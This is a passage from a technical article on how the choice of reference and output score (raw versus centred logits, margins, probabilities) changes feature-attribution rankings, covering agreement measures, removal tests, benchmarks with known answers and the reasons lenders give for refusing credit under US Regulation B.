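| Weight × activation | same | changes | changes |
| Weight × (activation − mean) | same | same | changes |
| Conductance | same | same | changes |

Rotating the axes can change any ranking of single units. Rotating units 2 and 3 of the example by 45 degrees changes their contributions to A from 2 and 3 to 6 and −1, while their combined contribution remains 5. With a zero reference, an analyst could choose axes so that one unit points along the whole activation vector and gets all 11 points of A's logit. Apollo Research treats this as correct behaviour for an attribution method, since the other units are then inactive.

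Rotation is a concern in the final layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under standard conditions, if two models with linear final layers give the same scores on every input, an invertible linear map connects their final hidden states. For softmax outputs, the weights can also differ by a vector common to all classes, which changes raw rankings but not centred ones. Fewer such maps are possible within a ReLU layer, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and a rotation before it would generally change the function. Rankings of single units are therefore easier to defend there than in layers without such a step. In those layers, ranking groups of units or directions is safer.

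Leaving hidden units out of the result also avoids the problem. The knowledge matrix in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* has one row per class, one column per input feature and a last column for the biases. For a ReLU network, its entries are gradient × input at almost every input, and each row adds up to the logit of its class. Reordering or rescaling hidden units does not change the matrix.

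The matrix still contains the class-common part. Class-centring subtracts the average row from every row, so that the rows add up to the centred logits. The paper defines this operation in its glossary but does not use it in its experiments, which compare raw matrices by the square root of their summed squared differences. If $\Delta M$ is the difference between two matrices with $C$ rows, $\Delta M^\circ$ its centred version and $\Delta\bar{m}$ its average row, then

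$$\|\Delta M\|^2 = \|\Delta M^\circ\|^2 + C\,\|\Delta\bar{m}\|^2$$

The second term can make two inputs look far apart because of changes that do not affect the probabilities. The experiments do not show how large this term is in practice. Invariance also does not guarantee usefulness, since on AlexNet with small CIFAR-10 images, ordinary penultimate activations outperformed knowledge matrices in five of six detectors of adversarial inputs.

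## Measuring how far a ranking moves

The three-unit example shows that the choice of reference and centring can reorder a ranking, but not how much it does so in a real classifier. An analyst can measure this without retraining the model by computing attributions under every combination of these choices and comparing the rankings. The comparison measures only how stable the ranking is, and a stable ranking can still describe the model wrongly.

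### The test

1. Fix the model, the preprocessing, the attribution method and the inputs. Draw the inputs at random from the cases that matter, before looking at any attributions. For each input, explain the same class throughout, normally the one the model predicts.
2. List the references and output scores to compare. Include only references that a competent analyst might have chosen for the question, because an absurd reference can reorder almost any ranking. Include at least the raw and centred logits, plus a margin if there is an obvious rival.
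3. Compute signed attributions for every pairing of reference and score. With IG, centred logits and margins follow from the raw-logit attributions by subtraction, but probabilities need their own runs.
4. Rank the features by the same rule in every setting, either signed or absolute.
5. Compare the rankings from different settings, separately for each input.
6. Repeat each setting with fresh random samples and with more points on the IG path. The disagreement between repeats is the noise floor, and a difference between settings counts only if it is clearly larger.

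Two references and two scores give four rankings and six pairwise comparisons per input. When there are many classes, running IG directly on the centred logit means that only two runs are needed per reference.

### Four measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares the position of each feature in two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ features and no ties,

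$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. In the three-unit example, units 1, 2 and 3 have ranks 1, 3 and 2 by raw contributions from zero, and ranks 3, 2 and 1 after centring. The rank differences are −2, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

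Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features. With $S$ pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in different orders,

$$\tau = \frac{S - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is easy to translate into swaps. A value of 0.6, for example, means that 80 per cent of pairs keep their order.

Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two rankings share. For unrelated rankings of $n$ features, the expected overlap is $k/n$, which is 0.005 for the top 5 of 1,000 features and 0.5 for the top 5 of 10. An overlap near 0.5 is therefore far above chance in the first case but about what chance would produce in the second. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top-$k$ list. Two top-five lists with four features in common have an overlap of 0.8 but a Jaccard index of 0.67.

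Sign agreement is the share of features whose attributions have the same sign in both settings. The sign of a tiny attribution is mostly noise, so *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the smallest quarter of the values.

| Rankings compared | Choice changed | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
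| Raw and centred, both from zero | Centring | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Raw and centred, both from the mean | Centring | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Zero and mean, both raw | Reference | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Zero and mean, both centred | Reference | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw from zero, centred from the mean | Both | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Centred from zero, raw from the mean | Both | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |

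These numbers only illustrate the measures, because with three units half of all random orders have a correlation of −0.5 or lower.

Spearman and Kendall correlations give a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. Two comparisons in the table have a Spearman correlation of 0.5, but only one keeps the same unit in first place. Top-k overlap does not measure the order within the top $k$, and it can change abruptly when two nearly equal features swap ranks at the cut-off. Sign agreement does not measure order at all. For example, units 2 and 3 have positive contributions in all four settings, including the two with exactly opposite rankings.

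The same explanations can look very different depending on the measure. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast a chaotic three-variable weather model, and compared attributions with references derived from the model's equations. When the attribution method and the reference came from different families, the signs still agreed in 65 to 76 per cent of cases, but the correlation between their sizes was only 0.19 to 0.33. Their network predicts numbers, not classes, but a classifier could show the same gap between sign agreement and size correlation. The safest choice is to report top-k overlap alongside one of the correlations, and to add sign agreement if the signs will be interpreted.

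### Separating the reference from centring

Comparing two settings that differ in one choice isolates the effect of that choice. In the three-unit example, the rankings with and without centring have a correlation of −0.5 when the reference is zero and 0.5 when it is the mean. The effect of centring therefore depends on the reference, which statisticians call an interaction. Correlations are a poor way to measure an interaction because they are not additive. Comparing which unit ranks higher in each pair shows it more clearly.

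| Pair | Raw, zero | Centred, zero | Raw, mean | Centred, mean | Cause of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Centring |
| Units 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Reference |
| Units 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Interaction |

If the analyst starts from raw contributions at zero, either change alone swaps units 1 and 2, and so do both together. The analyst cannot credit that swap to one choice alone. The same is true of a pair that swaps under each change alone but keeps its original order when both are made. For a real model, the analyst can calculate the share of pairs in each category for every input.

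For any method that is linear in the output, centring removes the class-common part of a feature's attribution. The interaction between centring and the reference is therefore the change in that part when the reference changes. Centring subtracts 6 from unit 1's attribution at the zero reference and 1.5 at the mean, so the interaction for unit 1 is 4.5. It is zero for units 2 and 3. If the class-common part is small from every reference, the analyst need not worry about centring and can concentrate on the reference.

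### The noise floor

Methods that average over random references give slightly different attributions on each run. Suppose the raw and centred rankings have a correlation of 0.90, but two runs of the raw ranking with different random seeds have a correlation of only 0.91. Sampling then reorders the list about as much as centring does, and the analyst needs more samples. Using the same random references for the raw and centred versions within each run also helps, because sampling error then affects both. A swap in rank is convincing if it happens in the same direction in nearly every run.

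The other source of noise is the sum that approximates IG's integral. The completeness check can miss errors that affect the ranking, because an attribution that is 0.4 too high cancels one that is 0.4 too low in the total. A better check is to double the number of points on the path and see whether the order changes.

This error is negligible in some networks. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses IG to score how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class. On three ImageNet networks, rankings computed with 20 points and with 300 points had average Spearman correlations of at least 0.9985.

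The error can also be very large. Nguyen measured it on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts language model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of its many blocks. The model can switch blocks abruptly along IG's path, which makes the output jump in a way the gradients don't capture. On 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output was 56 per cent of that change with 20 points along the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Holding the choice of blocks fixed reduced the gap at 200 points to 17 per cent.

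### Rankings under different output scores

Nguyen used the same model to test how much the choice of output score affects the rankings. A language model chooses each token by a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so every choice is a classification with thousands of classes. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public dataset, in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied IG to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of each chosen token, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens. The baseline was always zero embeddings, where embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

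| Scores compared | Spearman | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On average, two to three of the top five tokens stayed the same, depending on the scores. Someone using these lists to identify which words in a question produced the answer would often name different words after changing only the score.

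The rankings for the log-probability and the probability agree least, although gradient × input would rank the tokens identically for both scores. The disagreement must come from how IG combines points along its path, as it did for units 2 and 3 in the three-unit example, or from numerical error. In a large vocabulary, the chosen token may be improbable along most of the path, and IG gives those points little weight when explaining the probability.

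The experiment does not isolate the effect of centring, because moving from the logit to the log-probability removes the part common to all classes and also weights the competing classes by their probability. A fourth row with the centred logit would have separated the two effects. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the centred logit for GPT-2 because the raw logit of the target token is around −100. Attributions that add up to the raw logit would mostly explain that arbitrary offset.

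Nguyen's table also has no row comparing the same score at two different numbers of path points. The completeness gaps on this model are large, so some of the disagreement may come from numerical error. The correlations are good evidence that the choice of score can matter, but weak evidence of how much it matters in an ordinary image or tabular classifier.

### Rankings under different references

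In the same paper, Nguyen also tests the reference, but presents this as a change in which tokens may receive attribution. In one setting, all tokens start from zero. In the other, the tokens that the model has already generated start from their real embeddings, so they stay constant along the path and get no attribution. The prompt's tokens start from zero in both settings, yet their rankings in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.63 and a top-five overlap of 0.56. Changing the reference for some features changes the path, so it can reorder other features whose own reference stays the same.

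Removal tests on image classifiers provide indirect evidence of reordering. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies IG with three references to a ResNet18 network on 500 ImageNet images. On DiffID, a removal test in which higher scores are better, IG scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* that three similar tests depend only on the order of the pixels, and the same is true of DiffID. The order must therefore have changed enough to nearly double the score, but the scores do not show which pixels moved or how far.

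In an early study of this question, *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) trained a small two-class network on applications for home-equity credit. For each applicant, they computed IG and DeepLIFT attributions from many references and measured the spread. They found that changing the reference could affect an explanation as much as the applicant's profile did. The standard deviation was 0.002 for both methods when references were drawn at random from each feature's range. When the references were the ten points on the decision boundary closest to the applicant, it fell to 0.001 for IG and to zero, at three decimal places, for DeepLIFT.

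Some of that fall is automatic, since ten references close to the same applicant tend to be similar. The fall does not show that nearby references give better explanations. Standard deviation is also a poor measure of changes in ranking. Attributions of 10 and 5 can change to 8 and 4 without reordering, while attributions of 1.00 and 1.01 can swap places after a tiny change. Modarres and colleagues measured differences in rank, but only between the network's explanations and the weights of a logistic regression.

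Changing the reference seems to have barely moved the ranking in one study of brain recordings. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people, using 19 channels of electrical brain activity (EEG). They ranked the channels by IG, using as references a zero signal and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They describe Kendall's tau as consistently high across the five splits of the data, but give the values only in a chart. Their results section instead describes the references as a zero signal and subject-specific signals, so it is unclear which rankings they compared.

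High agreement would not be surprising here, because the researchers had rescaled every channel to a mean of zero. The zero reference is therefore the average signal, and noise drawn from the rescaled data also averages zero. A reference from the other diagnostic group would have been a harder test.

Šarčević and Frid's comparison of five methods also shows why the test has to keep the method fixed. IG and Grad-CAM agreed closely, with a tau of 0.93, but DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over a set of references, had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods. DeepSHAP used 40 training samples as references and IG did not, so the low agreement could be due to the references as much as the method.

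The strongest evidence of stability comes from *Visual-TCAV*, which tested five pairs of concept and class, such as stripes and zebra, with 200 images each. It compared zero, average and random activations as references at seven layers of each network. Average Spearman correlations with the zero-reference rankings were between 0.980 and 0.988 for average activations and between 0.969 and 0.980 for random activations. The changes in ranking are small, but they exceed numerical noise on the same networks.

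However, these correlations compare rankings of images by one concept, not rankings of concepts within an image. Suppose stripes contribute 5, 6 and 7 to three zebra images, measured from a zero reference, and grass contributes 4, 5 and 6. If switching to the mean reference lowers every stripes score by 3 and leaves grass unchanged, the images keep their order for both concepts and the correlation is 1, even though the leading concept in every image has changed from stripes to grass.

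None of these studies crosses references with centring, so the size of the interaction in trained multiclass networks remains unknown.

### How agreement scores mislead

Ties can make unrelated rankings look almost identical. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that absolute IG attributions for handwritten digits hardly changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced most of this agreement to the black reference. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in these images are black, so their attribution is zero for any network. When the same half of the features have zero attribution in both rankings, the Spearman correlation exceeds 0.8 even if the rest are unrelated, and when the same 80 per cent do, it is about 0.98.

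Sundararajan and Taly recommend correlating only the pixels that differ from the reference. With this restriction, the correlation fell to about 0.4 rather than zero, because both sets of attributions still contained the pixel brightnesses as a factor. Raw and centred attributions from one reference also share this factor, so a correlation of 0.4 between absolute rankings may be no better than chance. To find the chance level, an analyst can divide each attribution by the feature's distance from the reference, shuffle the resulting slopes among the features, and multiply each slope by its new feature's distance.

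When the references differ, leaving out tied features can remove the ones whose ranks change most. A comparison of black and white references, for example, would exclude the killer whale's black skin. The analyst should report the correlation with and without tied features, and give tied features their average rank. Software that breaks ties by position in the file creates spurious agreement between the rankings.

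Taking absolute values before averaging over references, rather than after, can also change the ranking. Suppose feature 1 has attributions of 4 and −4 from two references, and feature 2 has 1 and 1. Averaging first and then taking absolute values gives 0 and 1, so feature 2 ranks first. The opposite order gives 4 and 1, so feature 1 ranks first. Averaging first measures a feature's net contribution relative to the whole set of references, which is what Expected Gradients is meant to give. Taking absolute values first measures the typical size of its contribution when the input is compared with a single reference. Either can be useful, but an analyst who mixes them will mistake the difference for an effect of the reference.

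Pooling over inputs can hide changes in individual explanations. Imagine a lender that compares two references for its applicants.

| | Income, payments: reference 1 | Income, payments: reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First half of applicants | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Second half of applicants | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Average | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 |

Income ranks first in the average ranking under both references, even though switching references changes every applicant's top feature. Šarčević and Frid averaged absolute attributions over time, people and data splits before ranking the channels, so their result gives little information about any one patient. A study should compute rank agreement for each input separately and report the median, the agreement for the worst tenth of inputs, and the share of inputs whose top feature changed.

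Finally, unimportant features can dominate a correlation, either raising or lowering it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between attributions and measured effects for 1,024 attention heads in a language model. Its explanation is that about 900 of the heads have negligible effects, so their order is mostly noise. The arithmetic supports this, since if 124 heads were ranked perfectly and the other 900 were ranked below them in random order, the expected correlation would be $1 - (900/1024)^3$, or about 0.32.

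The opposite error is more serious for anyone who reads only the top of the list. Reversing the top 10 of 1,000 features and nothing else gives a Spearman correlation of 0.999998 and a top-10 overlap of 1.0, even though the feature that was first is now tenth. Top-1 and top-3 overlap would reveal the change, as would a correlation restricted to features that reach the top 10 in either ranking.

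## Checking which ranking to believe

A ranking can be stable without showing how a model works. For example, sorting a photograph's pixels from dark to light gives the same order for every reference, class and model, so it would pass any stability test, but the order contains no information about how a model reaches its prediction. Checking whether a ranking is correct requires evidence from outside the attributions. The most common check is to remove the top features and run the model again. An analyst can also try the method on a model built to use particular features, or compare two networks that ought to receive the same attributions.

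### How removal tests work

The deletion test scores a ranking for one input as follows.

1. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a chosen value, such as black or the dataset mean. For images, the test usually replaces a batch of pixels at a time.
2. Run the model and record an output, such as the logit or probability of the predicted class.
3. Replace the next feature, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue until no original features remain.
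4. Add up the recorded outputs, which measures the area under the curve they form.

The deletion test replaces features in ranked order. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in ranked order, so a higher score is better. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

The tester has to choose a replacement value and an output to track, the same two choices that made the rankings differ.

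### The replacement is also a reference

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ lowers the output by a fixed amount $a_i$. With $d$ features, removed in the order $u_1, \dots, u_d$, the deletion score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(F(x) - \sum_{j \le i} a_{u_j}\Big) = d\,F(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,a_{u_i}$$

The first feature removed has the largest multiplier, so sorting the features from the largest $a_i$ to the smallest gives the best score. Each $a_i$ equals $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the replacement value, which makes it IG's attribution with $r$ as the reference. On a linear model, the IG ranking that uses the test's replacement values as its reference therefore always scores best.

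The table shows the effect in the killer whale model. It gives deletion scores for three of the model's rankings, where lower is better. The last row is the average over all possible orders.

| Reference for the ranking | Order | Replace with black | Replace with mid-grey | Replace with blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | patch, water, body | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Mid-grey | body, patch, water | 2.2 | −1.55 | 1.2 |
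| Blurred copy | patch, body, water | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.8 |
| Random order | | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Each ranking beats the others when the test uses its own reference. The black and mid-grey rankings each do worse than a random order when the test uses the other's reference. A researcher who reported only one column could present either of these two as clearly the best.

Deep networks are not linear, so the match is looser, but the blurring tests by Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that it doesn't disappear.

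### The output that the test tracks

A test that tracks a raw logit can score a unit highly for adding the same amount to every class's logit. Unit 1 in the three-unit layer contributes only in this way. The next table gives deletion scores for three rankings of the units, with each deleted unit set to zero.

| Order of units | Raw logit of A | Centred logit of A | Margin of A over B | Probability of A |
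|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 7 | 7 | 7.5 | 2.23 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 15 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.48 |

When the test tracks the raw logit, the ranking with unit 1 first scores twice as well as either of the others. When it tracks any other output, that ranking comes last. Those other outputs also disagree on whether unit 2 or unit 3 should come first. The ranking with unit 3 first scores best on the centred logit, while the one with unit 2 first scores best on the margin over B and the probability. The best-scoring ranking is again the one that explains the tracked output, so the tester should track the output named in the question.

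### *Back to the Baseline*

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of replacement values. It begins with a linear model and compares two ways of removing features. When the test replaces features with zero, the best order sorts them by weight × value. IG from a zero reference and its equivalents on a linear model produce this order, as does RISE, which averages the model's output over many randomly masked inputs.

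When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best methods are then saliency, which is the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. But their proof has a sign error. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so the lowest deletion score comes from removing the features with the smallest weights first, the reverse of the order they give. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking still depends on what replaces the removed features.

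They then computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They tried 11 replacement schemes in four groups:

- **Single values:** zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour
- **Noise:** uniform or normal
- **The image's own content:** its average colour, or its pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- **Frequencies:** scrambling either the strengths or the positions of the waves that make up the image

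The ranking of methods under deletion changed greatly from one scheme to another, and this also happened on a vision transformer. Picard and colleagues show these changes in charts but report no rank correlations, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other studies. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but in a test with 10 schemes and 12 methods, the ranking still depended on the scheme.

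Insertion gave a much more stable order on the ResNet50, but this turned out to be a poor reason to trust it. The researchers measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80 per cent of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours methods that quickly restore something the network can recognise. The order may be stable because insertion measures this ability under every replacement scheme.

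None of the 11 replacement schemes removed information well while keeping the images realistic. With some schemes, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of replacement values, so the starting point was not neutral.

A generative model used to fill in removed pixels can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct ranking puts the snow first, so the test removes it first, but the generative model then fills the gap with more snow. In another example, removing random pixels and removing a structured region led to reconstructions with the same content and identical deletion scores, so the test gave no reason to prefer a ranking that picked the region over a random one.

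Their recommended replacement is a single image designed for each network and used for every input. An optimiser searches for an image that brings all the activations in the penultimate layer to zero, leaving only the class biases in the logits. To keep the image from looking too artificial, the search fixes the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and changes only its phase. This image gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data than the other schemes did.

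This replacement is a useful addition to a test, but it does not solve the circularity. For units in the penultimate layer, it is the same as the zero reference, so a unit that is steadily active on every input would look important. The researchers also measure removed information by how far the logits fall, which counts a fall shared equally by all classes, even though such a fall leaves the probabilities unchanged. The better trade-off also does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

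### When the reference matters more than the method

The DiffID scores in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* show how much the reference can affect a comparison of methods. The paper compares IG with two variants that follow different paths from the reference to the input. Guided IG first changes the features with the smallest gradients, and Spectral IG adds coarse structure before fine detail. The first row repeats IG's scores on the ResNet18 from the previous section.

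| Method | Zero image | Mean image | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as IG when the baseline is a zero image, but only slightly higher when it is a blurred copy of the input. Guided IG ranks first with the mean image as the baseline and last with the blurred copy.

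The paper's main comparison on the same network ranks ten methods, and IG with a black reference comes eighth. With a blurred copy of the image as its reference, IG scores 0.304, which would put it third. Blur IG, which gradually sharpens a blurred image, comes second with 0.312. Almost all of its advantage over ordinary IG with a black reference could therefore come from its starting point rather than its path.

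The paper does not state which replacement values DiffID used, so its results don't establish that blurred references are better. If the test also blurred the pixels, part of the gain is circular.

ROAD, another removal test, ranked the methods differently on the same network. It fills in removed pixels in a way meant to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing the class. SAMP, which searches for paths that concentrate attribution on few features, was third under DiffID but eighth under ROAD, while IG moved from eighth to fourth. Spectral IG came first in both tests, which is better evidence for it than either score alone.

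### Models with a known answer

An analyst who knows which features a model uses doesn't need to infer them by removing features. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small, hand-built networks for this purpose, each with one type of behaviour to test. The simplest returns a weighted sum of its features. In others, features cancel each other, interact or affect all classes equally.

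The known answers still depend on a reference, and Lee and colleagues use zero for most of them. In the weighted sum, they define a feature's true attribution as the fall in output when the feature is set to zero, which is its weight times its value. IG from zero therefore gets a perfect score. IG from the mean would be marked wrong by each feature's weight times its mean, even though it correctly measures the fall in output when the feature is set to its mean. The test can find mistakes in software, but it cannot show that zero is the right reference.

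Using zero as the reference causes a problem in a test of features that matter because they are zero. Lee and colleagues argue that an ideal method would give a non-zero attribution to a heart rate of zero, for example, because it should strongly affect a medical prediction. But their formula measures each feature's effect against zero, so the "true" attribution is also zero, as it was for the blood sugar level of zero. IG therefore had an error of 0.000 on this test even though it gave these features zero attribution, which is the failure the test was meant to detect.

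The comparison is better chosen in their models of logical AND and OR. Features in these models can only be −1 or 1, so zero is not a valid input. The answer is instead based on comparing the input with one that reverses the model's output, which suits the question of why the output was true rather than false.

The benchmark also tests centring directly. Some features in one classifier add the same amount to every logit, so a correct explanation of the prediction should give them zero attribution. DeepLIFT's average squared attribution on these features was 0.991 when explaining raw logits and 0.000 after the centring step from the original DeepLIFT paper. With Captum's older rule for softmax outputs it was 62.9, which led Lee and colleagues to discover that the rule's subtraction was in the wrong place.

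Centring must pass this test because it removes common contributions by definition. The result confirms that the code works and shows that raw logits fail in practice as well as in theory. It does not validate the rest of the ranking, since a method that gave every feature zero attribution would also have no error.

Hand-built networks avoid a problem with trained ones, which may not learn the rule the researcher intended. Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, IG placed 95 per cent of its attribution on or close to the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, this fell to 53 per cent. The network had a good reason to use the background in the second case, so the lower figure is probably not a failure of IG. A test that checks whether attribution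 falls on the labelled object would still count it as a failure.

### Planted triggers

Planting a trigger in a larger network provides a known answer to check rankings against. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to predict a chosen class whenever a particular pattern appeared. They then added the pattern to an image, computed attributions for the chosen class and restored the top-ranked pixels to their original values. If the ranking is good, this removes the pattern and the model stops predicting the chosen class. The benchmark also measures what share of the pattern's pixels were top-ranked.

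Using the original pixels avoids the unnatural images that other replacements create. Retraining the network on altered images is another common remedy, but Yang and colleagues point out that it changes the model being explained. The original image is still a reference, though. If IG used it as the baseline, only the pattern's pixels could get attribution, so IG would do extremely well. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have a clean copy to use this way.

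The benchmark's result favouring logits over probabilities for path methods such as IG does not hold in every test. For Spectral IG, explaining logits lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.129 on average. DiffID tracks the model's confidence, so it may simply give higher scores to explanations of confidence.

Yang and colleagues also tried contrastive outputs, which compare the chosen class with its rivals. For path methods, these did about as well as logits. For class activation maps, they describe the results as worse in the text but competitive in the summary of findings. The similar scores for path methods are not strong evidence that raw logits are safe, because a trigger that raises one class far above all the others should stand out with either output. The part common to all the logits matters most when several classes share the evidence.

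The researchers dropped one type of invisible trigger from their ImageNet tests because even random attributions could easily remove it. Without the comparison to random attributions, every method might have looked successful.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a check that needs neither removal nor a known answer. The check copies a network and adds a constant $m$ to every input the copy receives. It then cancels the shift by changing the biases in the copy's first layer from $b$ to $b - Wm$, where $W$ contains the layer's weights. The two networks give the same output and the same gradients for every pair of original and shifted inputs, so their attributions should also match.

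For the killer whale, suppose an engineer changes the brightness scale from 0 to 1 into −1 to 0 and corrects the model's constant:

$$\text{margin} = -4 \times \text{body} + 2 \times \text{patch} + 0.5 \times \text{water} - 1.5$$

The body now has a value of −1, the patch −0.1 and the water −0.6, and the margin is still 2. With a reference of zeros, IG gives the body 4, the patch −0.2 and the water −0.3. The same reference gave them 0, 1.8 and 0.2 on the old scale. The body moves from last to first because zero now means white instead of black.

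Kindermans and colleagues found that IG fails this check with a reference of zeros but passes with a black image, because the black image's pixel values shift along with the data. IG also passes with the dataset mean or a blurred copy of the input, for the same reason. Gradient × input fails because its reference is always zero.

This check takes little compute. A reference that fails it can be ruled out, because nothing about the model can explain why the ranking changed. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a white reference and a black one both pass even though they rank the whale's body at opposite ends of the list.

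An analyst can test the choice of output similarly, by adding the same function of the input to every logit. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the attributions should not change either. Centred logits and margins pass this test because the added function cancels out, which it does not do in raw logits.

### A combined protocol

These checks work best together, in an order that rules out bad candidates before the expensive tests begin.

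1. Write down the question, the reference and the output before computing any scores. If the question is why the model chose A and not B, track the margin of A over B in every test.
2. Shift the inputs and add a common function to the logits. Reject any setting whose ranking changes.
3. Run at least one test with a known answer. A small network with one class-common feature and one feature that matters when it is zero covers the two failures described here. Set the correct answers using the reference from the question, and do not assume zero.
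4. Score each remaining ranking with several replacement schemes. Include the reference behind each ranking and at least one scheme that matches none of them, and publish the full table.
5. Score random rankings in the same way. For images, use random patches as well as random pixels, because real attribution maps tend to form patches and the shape of the removed area affects the result. If a ranking does no better than these controls, the test provides no evidence for it.
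6. Give most weight to the results where the replacement differs from the ranking's own reference. A ranking that still wins there has real support. If each ranking wins only with its own reference, the tests cannot choose between them, and the analyst should keep the one whose reference matches the question.

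## What a disclosure audit should require

An organisation that explains its model's decisions usually discloses only the top of a ranking, such as the main reasons for refusing a loan. A disclosure audit has to establish which reference and model output were used to produce that list, and whether a different choice of either would have changed it. Most rules on automated decisions do not require this information, but US credit law comes close to requiring it.

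### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or a notice of the right to receive them. Under the official commentary, in the text published by the Federal Reserve, a lender that uses credit scores must give reasons that accurately describe factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

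It also describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of a group, and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below that average. The group can be all applicants, or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

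The group average is a reference in the sense used so far. On a scorecard that adds up points, a factor's attribution is its shortfall from that average with the sign reversed. Suppose the pass mark is 125 points and an applicant scores 75.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just accepted | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just accepted | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
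| Income | 20 | 26 | 35 | 6 | 15 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 24 | 25 | 9 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 22 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Recent applications | 18 | 26 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 128 | 122 | 53 | 47 |

Income is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it ranks fifth when the comparison is with applicants who only just passed, so a letter listing four reasons would omit it. A letter based on either comparison follows a method that the commentary accepts. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which group it used or to explain how a named factor counted against them.

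This part of the commentary still appears to be in force. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. The final rule, CFPB (2026), concerns liability for disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The summary of the changes in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* covers the same subjects and does not mention reasons for denial. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress.

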